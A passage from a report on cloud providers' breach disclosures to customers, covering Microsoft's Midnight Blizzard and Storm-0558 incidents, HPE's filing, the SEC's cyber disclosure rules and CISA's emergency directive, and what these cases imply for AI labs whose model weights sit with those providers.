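Microsoft wrote only in its blog post that it had "no evidence" that the group had any access to "customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems". It furnished the post to the SEC but did not file it, so investors can't sue over the post under the section of the Securities Exchange Act that covers misleading statements in filed documents. General anti-fraud law still applies.

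The reassurance also depended on how thoroughly Microsoft had searched, and the company was a week into its investigation and didn't say which logs it had checked. A lab renting Azure machines couldn't tell whether "AI systems" meant Microsoft's own models, the machines customers used, or both.

Customers could still act on a few details. According to the post, the group got in with a password spray, which means trying common passwords against many accounts, and found an old test account with permissions that gave access to corporate email. A lab could look for forgotten accounts of its own, review what its staff had emailed to Microsoft's security and legal teams, and change any passwords or keys it found in those emails. It would be guessing, though, because Microsoft didn't identify the mailboxes or the companies whose messages were in them. Microsoft promised to notify customers "if any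 action is required", which left Microsoft to decide whether action was required.

### The amendment of March 2024

Microsoft (2024) amended the filing on 8 March, seven weeks later. The company had by then determined that the group was using information obtained in the attack "to gain, or attempt to gain" access to some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems. The attack was continuing, and Microsoft warned that further unauthorised access might occur.

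Microsoft's January statement may still have been correct, since the group may have reached the source code afterwards. But a customer that had read "no evidence" as "no access" would have had to reconsider. The new wording was also vague. It didn't distinguish successful break-ins from failed ones, and "internal systems" could mean anything from a payroll database to the control plane.

Microsoft still reported no material impact on its operations. It changed one word in its statement about its finances. In January it had not yet determined "whether" a material impact was likely, and in March it had not yet determined "that" one was. The March wording could mean that Microsoft had looked into the question and found no reason for concern, or that it hadn't finished looking. Customers can't learn anything about their own risk from either version.

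The warning about further access was probably the most useful part of the amendment for customers. A cautious lab could have responded by replacing every secret it had ever shared with Microsoft, without waiting to hear whether its own messages had been stolen. Microsoft referred readers to its blogs, and to updates it might send directly to customers, for anything more specific.

Microsoft made both filings before Gerding's May 2024 statement. Today, a company that has not found such an incident to be material could report it under Item 8.01 or file nothing.

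### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the same group

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and cloud services, filed under Item 1.05 on 24 January 2024, five days after Microsoft. Like Microsoft, it had found Midnight Blizzard in its email and reported no material impact. HPE was the customer in this case, because the intruder was in its "cloud-based email environment".

HPE gave a longer history than Microsoft. A source HPE didn't name had told it on 12 December 2023 that the group was in its email. HPE's investigation found that the group had been taking data from a small percentage of mailboxes since May. HPE had also been warned in June about stolen files, and it now thought the theft was probably part of the same activity. After the June warning, it had investigated, taken steps to remove the intruder, and decided that the incident wasn't material.

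The most worrying part for HPE's own customers is that HPE hired outside experts in June and believed it had dealt with the problem, then learned six months later that the group had been in its mailboxes too. Some of those mailboxes belonged to sales and marketing staff, who presumably wrote to customers. In its filing, HPE doesn't mention customers' data or systems, or suggest anything customers should do.

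HPE filed 43 days after the December warning, but it may still have met the four-day limit. The limit runs from when a company determines that an incident is material, and companies didn't have to comply with Item 1.05 until 18 December 2023.

### When a company misleads investors

Even before Item 1.05 existed, listed companies could be penalized for misleading breach disclosures, because general securities law already prohibited misleading statements. In October 2024 the SEC settled with four companies over how they had described the SolarWinds hack's effect on them. In that attack, which came to light in 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in software updates from the company SolarWinds.

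Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that Unisys had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had already taken data. Avaya had disclosed that intruders accessed a "limited number" of emails, but not that they also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud file storage.

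The Mimecast case is the most relevant to customers, because Mimecast runs a hosted email security service. The SEC found that Mimecast played down the attack by not disclosing what kind of source code the intruder took or how many encrypted customer credentials the intruder accessed. Customers would have wanted to know both, but the SEC acted to protect investors. A customer that relied on a misleading filing generally can't sue under the anti-fraud rules unless it traded the company's shares.

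SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda objected to the settlements. In a statement quoted by SIFMA, they wrote that the SEC should treat hacked companies "as victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one".

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security in October 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about the 8-K in which SolarWinds had disclosed the hack. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

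Lawyers disagree about how strictly the SEC will enforce these disclosure rules. Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025) predicts that Item 1.05 will get less attention from SEC staff, be revised, or both, because the chairman, Paul Atkins, has signalled doubts about it. A month later, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026) reported that lawyers were preparing for continued scrutiny. The SEC dropped the SolarWinds case, which fits Covington's view better, but a single case is weak evidence.

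### The campaign to rescind the rule

Peirce and Uyeda had voted against the rule in 2023, and a resolution in Congress to overturn it failed. *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (Anagnosti and Llewellyn, 2025) reports that the campaign against the rule picked up again after the SEC got a Republican majority in 2025. On 22 May 2025 the five trade associations behind the later letter petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05.

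They argued that public disclosure undercuts the confidential reports companies make to government, and that it can alert attackers before anyone has contained the problem. They also complained that criminals use the rule for extortion. One ransomware gang did so in November 2023, before the rule took effect, when it reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for not disclosing the attack.

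The associations repeated the request in their April 2026 letter, as part of a wider review of disclosure rules on which Atkins (2026) had invited comments in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*. They added that insurers and shareholders' lawyers can use an early, incomplete filing against the company. They also cited the move to Item 8.01 as a sign that companies disclose incidents without a special rule. The figures may also show that companies, when they have a choice, prefer the item that sets no deadline and doesn't require them to describe the impact.

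The banks point out that financial institutions already face at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements. They also want Congress to keep a law that protects confidential sharing of threat information, as Pape (2026) reported in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*. But confidential reports, like those under CIRCIA, don't have to reach customers. If the SEC rescinded Item 1.05, customers would lose one of the few notices that a provider can't send only to officials.

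Consumer groups also took part in the dispute. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists a joint submission from Consumer Reports, the Consumer Federation of America and two other organisations, dated 17 July 2025. The National Association of Manufacturers had commented a month earlier.

As of late November 2026, the SEC doesn't appear to have proposed any change to Item 1.05, though it has proposed changes to other disclosure rules. Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda* describes proposals on half-yearly reporting and shareholder votes, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes a November proposal on executive pay. The SEC could still propose a change to Item 1.05 under a project called "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices", which it had tentatively scheduled for October 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2026). It would then have to invite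 comments and explain why it had changed its position, as Anagnosti and Llewellyn point out, so the rule should remain in force for some time.

### What changes when a lab lists its shares

A private company without public reporting duties doesn't have to file an 8-K, so such a lab wouldn't have to tell investors through the SEC if somebody stole its model weights. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 and would take on that duty once the SEC declares its registration effective. Until then, the prospectus mustn't mislead buyers, so Anthropic would probably have to amend it if somebody stole one of its leading models.

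A listed lab's duty to disclose still applies when it stores its weights on somebody else's machines, because the SEC's definition of a company's information systems covers those "owned or used by" it. One theft could therefore require the lab to file while its much larger provider has nothing to report. The provider's other customers might first hear of the intrusion from the lab, if the lab chose to name the provider.

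The lab would still need its provider to tell it about the theft. If it heard on 8 May, as in the earlier example, it could hardly take long to decide that losing its best model matters to shareholders, so investors might know by mid-May. To describe the scope and timing of the theft, the lab would need the provider's records within days. A lab planning to list has good reason to write access to those records into its hosting contract before listing. If the thief was a foreign government, the lab might also ask the Attorney General for permission to delay disclosure.

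Listed companies must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk, including whether they have processes to oversee risks from outside suppliers. These descriptions could give outsiders a first look at how a lab supervises its cloud providers, but SIFMA finds that they have become similar across companies. The SEC has proposed lighter rules for companies in their first five years after listing. A&O Shearman's examples of what would be relaxed are pay disclosures and audits of financial controls, not breach reports.

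The banks' fallback request could matter more to AI developers than their main one. If the SEC keeps its cyber disclosure rules, the banks want them to cover only systems "within the registrant's control", and only incidents that materially disrupt a company's business or are likely to. Under those definitions, if an intruder copied a checkpoint from a rented storage service, a publicly listed lab could argue that it had no incident to report, because the copying didn't disrupt its business and the lab doesn't control the machines.

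## What did Microsoft tell customers about Storm-0558, and when?

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft called Storm-0558 read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations, and email in 503 related personal accounts. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, interviewed Microsoft, several victims and US government investigators, and linked the group to China's government.

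The group got into the mailboxes of US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The group wanted email rather than AI models. It forged logins with a stolen Microsoft key, so customers could do very little to keep it out.

### How one key opened so many mailboxes

Storm-0558 had a copy of a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so it could sign its own login tokens and open mailboxes without knowing anybody's password.

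Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021 but put it off. That year it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether, after a large outage linked to its manual replacement process. It had no automatic warning for keys that were too old.

A consumer key should not have given access to business or government email. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company began publishing its consumer and business keys in one place in 2018, and its mail system started using that shared list in 2022. The software for checking tokens checked that a signature was genuine, but not that the key was the right type for the account. The mail system's developers assumed it checked both. The Board concluded that the stolen key and this flaw gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email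 service.

### Who found the intrusion, and who heard when

The State Department found the intrusion, not Microsoft. The table gives the main dates, most of them from the Board.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2023 | Earliest access that Microsoft identified |
| 6 June | The group first gets into Commerce Department mail |
| 15 June | State notices odd access to its mail |
| 16 June | State reports it to Microsoft |
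| 19 June | Microsoft notifies an organisation in the UK |
| 23 June | Microsoft notifies Commerce |
| 24 June | Microsoft invalidates the stolen key |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers that the group is forging tokens |
| About 4 July | Microsoft starts notifying individuals |
| 11 July | First public post |
| 14 July | Second public post, with technical details |
| 6 September | Third post, with a probable cause |
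| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects the third post |

The compromise was on Microsoft's side, but Microsoft spent the first ten days looking for a more ordinary break-in, in which the group had stolen customers' passwords or taken over their devices. Microsoft's early advice also led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to suspect that the group was stealing tokens from phones and other devices. The NCSC lost two days collecting as many of those devices from victims as it could.

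A customer needs to know when the group's access began and ended to decide which of its own logs to search, but both dates are uncertain. The Board heard that the intrusion may have started before 15 May, which Microsoft's standard logs couldn't rule out because they went back only 30 days. The Board says the key was invalidated on 24 June, two days before Microsoft found that anyone was forging tokens with it, and doesn't explain why the company would have disabled the key before then.

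Microsoft notified Commerce a week after State's report, and 17 days after the group first got into Commerce's mail. The Board doesn't say when Microsoft learned that Commerce was a victim, so outsiders can't tell whether the notice would have met a 72-hour limit like the one in Microsoft's 2025 addendum. Microsoft was also slow to contact CISA because it wanted to be surer of the cause before sharing data, and CISA eventually approached Microsoft.

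In its first public post, Microsoft (2023) wrote that Storm-0558 had reached about 25 organisations with an "acquired" consumer key, but didn't explain how the group got it. It told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that, according to its investigations, anyone it hadn't contacted was unaffected.

That reassurance was reliable only if Microsoft's list of victims was complete, and its first count for the UK, three accounts, was too low. A customer that had overlooked Microsoft's message would also have wrongly concluded from the post that it was unaffected.

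Microsoft reported forged tokens only in its email services. Researchers at Wiz then worked out that the key could also sign tokens for many other kinds of application. Microsoft told the Board it was confident, from its logs and from tracking the group, that the intrusion had affected only Exchange Online. An AI lab whose internal tools relied on Microsoft logins would largely have had to trust that conclusion.

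### The log that most victims hadn't bought

The State Department caught the intrusion partly because it had paid for a more expensive licence. Exchange Online can record access to individual messages in a log called MailItemsAccessed, but in 2023 Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium auditing product. The department's security team had used the log to build an alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had produced false positives before, and the activity in June could also have been innocent, but the team investigated anyway.

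Few of the other victims, if any, had bought the log. Microsoft switched it on for them after the discovery, but had no earlier entries to give them because it hadn't collected any for customers without the licence.

Microsoft first reported that the group had taken the Commerce Department's data on 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft said some of its information came from extra logs available to its internal teams. Commerce asked for those logs to make its own assessment and check whether the group had reached the department's other bureaus. Microsoft shared parts of the department's audit logs and some network addresses to search for, but the Board found that these weren't enough for a complete assessment.

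The UK victims didn't have the log either, so the NCSC couldn't verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

The Board wanted providers to stop charging extra for detailed security logs. It recommended a minimum standard under which providers would log every access to a customer's business data, including their own, give the customer those logs for free, and keep them for at least six months.

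Providers have a stronger case for charging customers to analyse such logs than for charging for the logs themselves, because a customer can hire analysts after a break-in, but nobody can later create a log that the provider never kept. Providers can fairly point out that the logs are enormous and that most customers wouldn't read them. The Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to.

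Microsoft gave way quickly on the principle. On 19 July 2023, eight days after the first public post, CISA (2023) announced that many Microsoft customers would get expanded logs at no extra charge. Delivery took much longer:

- The wider rollout began in September 2023, according to Microsoft.
- In February 2024, CISA announced that all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit product would get the expanded logs whatever their licence. Microsoft also raised the default retention period from 90 to 180 days.
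- In May 2024, a Microsoft employee posting as arishojaswi (2024), in *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit*, announced that MailItemsAccessed was available to standard customers as a public preview.
- Microsoft planned to finish the general release by mid-September 2024, about 14 months after CISA's announcement.

Some customers also had to change their settings. A mailbox with customised audit settings might not record the new events, and an administrator had to run a command for each standard user before that user's entries would reach the central audit log. If a company missed these instructions, its free log could have been empty. Customers with the premium product still get longer default retention.

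### Warnings that looked like spam

Microsoft warned individuals by text message, email to their recovery addresses and pop-ups in its authenticator app. Some victims told the FBI that they thought the warnings might be spam and ignored them. The FBI first notified the officials with the most sensitive information, then decided to notify every account owner it had identified.

Congressman Bacon got an email from Microsoft prompting him to change his password. He thought it looked odd, so he changed the password without using the link. A month later the FBI contacted him, and he learned that someone had been in his personal email. The FBI assured him he had done nothing wrong and said the intrusion came from a compromise at Microsoft. Microsoft sent him details at some point, but its first message gave him little reason to think a foreign government had read his mail. A new password wouldn't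 have kept out a group that could forge tokens, although by then Microsoft had probably disabled the key used to forge them.

Legal restrictions also delayed disclosure. The group had read the personal accounts of some government employees, and Microsoft was initially barred from giving their names to their employers. Microsoft recommended that the government get a warrant. On 10 July, more than three weeks after State's report, Microsoft gave the FBI a list of affected US accounts. A lab could face a similar delay if an intruder searched its engineers' personal email for passwords.

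Microsoft notified organisations through their tenant administrators, which probably worked better. But the Commerce Department complained that Microsoft had publicly named it as a victim without warning it first.

### A cause that Microsoft couldn't support

By late summer, customers still didn't know how the group had got the key. On 6 September, Microsoft announced that its technical investigation had concluded and offered an explanation:

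1. In April 2021, the system that signs consumer logins crashed and saved a snapshot of what it was doing, known as a crash dump.
2. Crash dumps should leave out signing keys, but a software fault let the key into this one.
3. Microsoft moved the crash dump from its isolated production network to its ordinary corporate network, where engineers look for the causes of crashes.
4. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who could open the file.

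Microsoft admitted that it had no logs showing the theft, and called its account of how the theft happened only the "most probable mechanism". That caveat covered only the last step, the theft itself. Microsoft presented the key's presence in the crash dump as a finding of its investigation. It also wrote that it had corrected the fault that let the key into the dump and the scanning that failed to detect it.

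Customers could reasonably conclude that Microsoft knew how the key had got out and had fixed the problem. The next day, Paganini (2023) reported in *Chinese cyberspies obtained Microsoft signing key from Windows crash dump* that the group had stolen the key from a crash dump. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised Microsoft's transparency but said that the post raised as many questions as it answered.

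The explanation also implied that customers should check more than two years of their own records, from April 2021 to June 2023. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023), pointed out that customers with the cheaper E3 licence could look back only to June 2023, and those with the more expensive E5 licence only to September 2022.

Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, 188 days after publication. By then the Board was finishing its review and had asked repeatedly about a correction.

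This is the Board's central criticism of how Microsoft communicated. Losing a signing key is serious, but the Board considers it far worse not to know how it was lost, because the company then can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness. Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses without establishing which was right, and the Board couldn't rule out that the group had taken other keys. A lab deciding in late 2023 whether to put its model weights on Azure would have read that Microsoft had found and fixed the problem.

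Microsoft put the correction above the original post, which still includes the statement that the investigation has concluded. It kept its leading hypothesis, that operational errors let the key out and that the group got it through the engineer's account, but withdrew some of the supporting detail. In September it had written that moving the crash dump was consistent with its standard processes. In March it explained that it had meant only that its rules hadn't prohibited the move, so it could have happened.

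### How Microsoft answered the criticism

Early in the review, Microsoft told the Board that the errors in the post were "not material". The Board disagreed, and it had the better argument. Microsoft's view has some support because, as it wrote in its correction, neither the number of victims nor its advice to customers had changed. But a customer deciding whether to stay with Microsoft would also want to know whether another key could get out the same way.

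When the Board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing how it was considering updating its statements would disclose privileged information, meaning its confidential communications with lawyers. That might justify withholding those discussions, but it doesn't explain the delay. Microsoft eventually published a statement that it hadn't found the crash dump, and it could have done so earlier without revealing any legal advice.

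Microsoft was much more contrite after the Board published its report in April 2024. In written testimony to a congressional committee that June, the company's president accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised and apologised to those affected (Smith, 2024, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*). He wrote that 16 of the Board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft and that the company was acting on all of them. He also deflected some criticism at the hearing, according to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024).

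Microsoft is making these changes through its Secure Future Initiative, a security programme it launched in November 2023 and expanded after the Board's report. Smith said the effort involved the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers and told Congress that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress. His examples of work on the Board's recommendations included storing signing keys in dedicated hardware and replacing them automatically. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* notes sceptically that Microsoft kept developing its main products, whereas it had halted their development during a security drive 22 years earlier.

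The programme is unfinished. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are close and twelve with significant progress. Microsoft's summary, *Securing our future* (2026), reports that phishing-resistant login protection covers 99.97% of the company's user-device pairs, and that the company added more than 100 ways of detecting attacks in a year. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they mostly concern how it protects its systems. Customers can't tell from them how soon Microsoft would report another stolen key or correct a mistake. Microsoft has, however, changed how it notifies customers about state-backed attackers. It now shows these warnings inside Defender, its security product, where a company's security staff are more likely to see and trust them.

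### What the Board asked providers to do

The Board's Recommendations 14 to 18 cover what cloud providers should disclose. They aren't binding, though the Board suggested that the government consider putting Recommendation 14 into its contracts.

Under recommendation 14, US providers would report to the US government every suspected state-backed attack on their infrastructure or corporate systems, even where no law requires it. Because suspicion is enough, the trigger is earlier than in FedRAMP's 2026 rule. Such reporting might have brought CISA into the Storm-0558 investigation sooner, but it wouldn't by itself get any information to a lab.

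Recommendation 15 does include customers. Providers would be open with them, from the start of an investigation, about what they know and what they don't. This could be the most valuable of the five for an AI developer. If a provider admits it has no file-access logs for the first two weeks of a break-in, the developer knows to assume the worst about that period.

In Recommendation 16, the Board says providers should promptly correct significant factual errors. It set no deadline, and the provider would presumably decide which errors are significant. Microsoft thought its error wasn't material, so it could have left the September post uncorrected and still claimed to be following the recommendation. A lab could write a firmer version into its contract, with a deadline for correcting any error in what the provider has told it about the cause, the dates or the systems involved.

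Recommendation 17 is for providers to publish all their security flaws in the public CVE catalogue, including flaws that customers don't have to fix themselves, such as the faulty token check. Microsoft and Google's 2024 commitment falls well short of this because it covers only flaws they rate as critical.

Recommendation 18 responds to the warnings that victims took for spam. Providers, the government and phone makers would develop an instantly recognisable alert for serious cases, modelled on the "amber alerts" that American phones display when a child is abducted. The phone's operating system could show the warning itself, making it harder to confuse with a phishing email. This would suit someone in Congressman Bacon's position, but a lab would still need to make sure that the alert reached somebody with the authority to move its weights.

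## How did customers learn what Midnight Blizzard had taken from Microsoft?

Less than seven months after disabling the key that Storm-0558 had stolen, Microsoft found Midnight Blizzard in its employees' email. The group, which the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had copied messages between Microsoft and its customers, some of which contained passwords. Microsoft notified customers in stages, telling some for the first time in late June 2024, more than five months after it detected the intrusion.

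### How the group reached the mailboxes

The intrusion began in late November 2023. In its technical guidance of 25 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) described how the group got from one weak password to the company's email:

1. It aimed its password spray at a small number of accounts, slowly enough not to trigger a lockout. The old test account that it opened lacked multifactor authentication, a second login check such as a code from a phone.
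2. It then took over an old test application that had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems.
3. It created more applications, and a new user account to approve them.
4. It used the old application to give the new ones a role that let them open employees' mailboxes.

Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January and traced it in its audit logs. Midnight Blizzard had sent its traffic through home internet connections with constantly changing addresses, so Microsoft warned that searching for known bad addresses wouldn't be enough to detect it. A customer that found none of those addresses in its logs couldn't rule out an attack.

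### What Microsoft announced in January and March

In its first public post, on 19 January, Microsoft (2024) described a theft from its own staff. Midnight Blizzard had initially looked for information about itself, and Microsoft was notifying the employees whose email the group had read. Microsoft attached this post, which included the "no evidence" reassurance for customers, to its securities filing.

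Seven weeks later, on 8 March, Microsoft amended that filing and confirmed in a new post that the group had accessed some source code repositories and internal systems (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft said the group was also trying to use "secrets of different types", including some that customers had shared with the company by email. Password guessing and some other parts of the attack had grown as much as tenfold in February. According to its securities filing, Microsoft had removed the group's access in mid-January, but Fortune (2024) reported on 9 March that the company was still trying to evict the hackers.

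Microsoft added that it had found no evidence of a compromise of "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems", meaning the machines and software it runs for customers. But an intruder with a stolen password can get into a customer's account even when those systems work as designed.

### Why customers' passwords were in Microsoft's email

Eric Goldstein, a senior official at CISA, told reporters that customers sometimes share credentials in a "troubleshooting ticket" or a piece of code, which he called bad practice, according to Federal News Network. For example, an engineer who can't get a script to read a storage folder might email the script to the provider's support team with the access key still in it. If nobody changes the key after support fixes the fault, anyone who reads that email months later can use the key to open the folder.

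The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave the clearest public example, reported in *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up in Russian-backed* (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024). VA officials said Midnight Blizzard found a set of credentials in the stolen emails and used it around January to enter a test environment in the department's Microsoft cloud account. The login lasted one second. The officials thought the group was probably checking whether the credentials worked before attempting something bigger.

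The department learned of this in March. It then changed the exposed credentials and its other login details for Microsoft systems, and found no further credentials or sensitive messages in the stolen emails. Microsoft didn't know about the intrusion before 12 January, and the published dates are too vague to show whether an earlier notice could have prevented the login.

### Emergency Directive 24-02

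CISA can issue emergency directives that civilian federal agencies must obey. It sent one, *ED 24-02*, to agencies on 2 April 2024. That day, the Cyber Safety Review Board published its report on the earlier Storm-0558 intrusion, in which it wrote that it was troubled by this second intrusion, by Midnight Blizzard. CyberScoop revealed the directive that week in *Federal government affected by Russian breach of Microsoft*, and CISA published it on 11 April.

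The directive applied to "affected agencies", those whose correspondence with Microsoft the group was known to have stolen. CISA judged that the theft posed a "grave and unacceptable risk" to them and set these deadlines:

- **Immediately:** agencies that knew or suspected that particular passwords, keys or login tokens were exposed had to deal with them.
- **8 April:** all affected agencies had to report their progress to CISA.
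- **30 April:** agencies with exposed credentials had to reset credentials in the associated applications, shut down applications they no longer used, and search their account logs for signs of misuse.
- **30 April:** all affected agencies had to identify the full content of their correspondence with the compromised Microsoft accounts and assess the damage it could do.
- **1 May:** all affected agencies had to update CISA, with weekly reports after that from any still dealing with exposed credentials.

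An agency that found an exposed credential through its own analysis had to notify CISA and take the same steps on a timetable the two would agree on.

Microsoft agreed to give agencies the metadata (such as sender, recipient and date) for any of their stolen emails that contained credentials. It would also supply metadata for all the stolen federal correspondence if the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, the government's single point of contact for the incident, asked for it. CISA promised agencies instructions for accessing the emails' contents.

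Agencies therefore depended on Microsoft for the basic facts. An agency could search its own sent mail for passwords, but it couldn't tell which Microsoft mailboxes the group had opened. CISA acknowledged this when it explained that it had first sent the directive only to agencies because the required actions were "predicated on notification of exposed credentials by Microsoft".

Three months after it detected the intrusion, Microsoft was still working out which credentials had been exposed. Goldstein wouldn't disclose how many agencies were affected and said the number could change. He also said that CISA knew of no agency that had "experienced a compromise as a result of credential exposure", according to CyberScoop's *CISA emergency directive tells agencies to fix credentials after Microsoft breach*. The VA later described a one-second login to a test environment, which is hard to reconcile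 with Goldstein's statement unless he didn't count it as a compromise.

Private companies got much less help. CISA warned that the theft might also have affected other organisations and encouraged them to contact their Microsoft account team with questions, but the directive gave CISA no power to make Microsoft answer.

CISA closed the directive on 8 January 2026, together with nine others. HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026) reprints CISA's three reasons: the directive had achieved its objectives, its requirements no longer matched the current risk, and changes in practice had made it obsolete. CISA gave the same reasons for two older directives, so these reasons provide little evidence about what agencies found in their stolen email.

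### The notices of June 2024

In late June, Microsoft began telling customers which of their emails Midnight Blizzard had read. Some already knew that the breach had affected them, but others were learning of it for the first time, according to *More Microsoft Customers Learn Russian Hackers Saw Their Emails* (Gorrivan et al., ITPro Today, 2024). The article lists the Peace Corps and the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees government-funded news services abroad, among the public bodies notified. It also cites an earlier report that the hack had exposed more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities.

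Microsoft didn't publish a total number of victims. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, counted more than 500 unique links in the notices and concluded that there were at least 500 victims, according to BornCity's *Midnight Blizzard hack*. His estimate assumes that no organisation received more than one link.

Microsoft offered customers unusually good evidence. It built a secure system in which a customer's staff could read the stolen emails themselves, whereas the Commerce Department got only partial logs after Storm-0558. But before its staff could search the emails for passwords, the customer had to fill in a form with its tenant's identification number, an access code and the names of people who could nominate reviewers. Microsoft then had to contact those people, who would choose the reviewers.

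Many recipients thought the notice was a phishing attempt. This was a sensible suspicion, since the message asked for details of their account through an unfamiliar link. BornCity describes the linked site as a simple Azure web app whose security certificate didn't name Microsoft. Information Age reported two further problems:

- According to Beaumont, the emails failed SPF and DKIM, checks that help a mail system verify who sent a message, so spam filters could easily have caught them.
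- Microsoft sent the emails to tenant administrators instead of posting them in its administration portal, its usual process for data breaches. Beaumont pointed out that these are supposed to be emergency accounts without a mailbox.

Thanos Vrachnos, a consultant, said all of his clients who received the notice worried it was fake. Some asked about it on public forums or called their Microsoft account managers. Some victims of Storm-0558 had reacted the same way a year earlier. Beaumont praised Microsoft's openness and thought it was "genuinely" trying, but wanted it to learn how to notify organisations.

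The notices could still have satisfied a contract like Microsoft's 2025 addendum, which leaves the method of delivery to Microsoft.

### Why some customers waited until June

Microsoft said the June messages gave "increased detail for customers who have already been notified" and included some new notifications as its investigation continued. Neowin's *Microsoft reveals even more emails to customers were accessed by Russia-based hackers* took this statement from Reuters. Microsoft also broadened its public descriptions of whom it was notifying over those months.

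| Date in 2024 | Customers that Microsoft notified or promised to notify |
|---|---|
| 19 January | Any that needed to take action |
| 8 March | Those whose secrets it had found in the stolen email |
| By 2 April | Also all federal agencies whose correspondence it had identified as stolen |
| Late June and early July | Those that had corresponded with an email account the group had accessed |

This order makes sense as triage. A customer whose password was exposed needs a warning sooner than one whose stolen emails contain nothing sensitive, and someone has to read the emails to find out which customers had passwords exposed.

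Microsoft could probably have given a short warning much earlier. It was already notifying employees on 19 January, so it knew at least some of the mailboxes the group had opened. It could have listed the outside organisations that had written to those mailboxes and told them to change any passwords they had ever emailed. Some of those warnings would have been unnecessary, because the group had taken only some of the emails. But changing a password takes little effort, and the group was already trying the ones it had found.

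Customers also had to trust that Microsoft's selection was complete. Office Watch asked whether they should, given the company's interest in limiting the damage. A customer could check the emails in the portal against its own records, but that wouldn't reveal whether Microsoft had missed any. In its notice, Microsoft promised access only to emails exchanged between it and the customer. It didn't mention messages its employees sent each other about a customer, and the customer has no copies of those.

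### What this implies for an AI developer

The customers named in these reports are public bodies, so applying the case to an AI developer is an inference. If an intruder reads a provider's office email, anything a developer has sent the provider may be exposed, even if the intruder never reaches the machines that store the developer's model weights.

Credentials are the most urgent problem. If a lab had emailed support a key to its checkpoint storage, the intruder could use that key to copy the weights through the ordinary customer interface. The provider could then accurately report that its hosting platform was intact, and the lab would have to find the theft in its own logs. If the notice came late, the relevant logs might already be deleted. A customer that first heard on 27 June and kept 180 days of logs could search back only to 30 December, about a month after the intrusion began,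 or to 29 March if it kept 90 days.

Support tickets can be useful to an intruder even if they contain no passwords. A lab that trains on thousands of chips probably reports faults all the time, and its tickets may include folder names, error logs and the names of engineers with administrator accounts. Emails about a new data centre might describe how its network connects to the lab's other systems. Microsoft thought Midnight Blizzard might be using what it stole to build "a picture of areas to attack".

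Such architecture details are less dangerous than a working key, because a well-designed system should stay secure even when an attacker knows its layout, but they are much harder to replace. The publicly known harm to customers is small, and the clearest example is the one-second login at the VA. The same route could do far more damage to a company whose main asset is a few files.

A lab could ask its provider to extend its promise of breach notice to emails, tickets and internal documents about the lab, since the standard terms may cover only some of these. The 72-hour limit in Microsoft's 2025 addendum applies to data from support and consulting work. That might include a key in a support ticket, but it less clearly includes a key in an email to a salesperson.

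The lab can also protect itself without waiting for a notice. It can ban staff from emailing credentials, use keys that expire within hours, and keep a list of everything it has shared with each provider. A lab with that list could have acted on the day of Microsoft's first post, but it would still have needed Microsoft to tell it which tickets and network plans Midnight Blizzard had read.

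## What happens when provider and customer dispute whose breach it was?

Most notice clauses cover only a breach of the provider's own security. If an intruder logs in with a customer's stolen password, the provider can argue that its own security was not breached and that it does not have to notify the customer. Snowflake's customers faced a version of this argument in 2024, as did Oracle's in 2025, when Oracle denied a breach of its cloud but admitted that someone had broken into two of its old servers.

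### The Snowflake thefts

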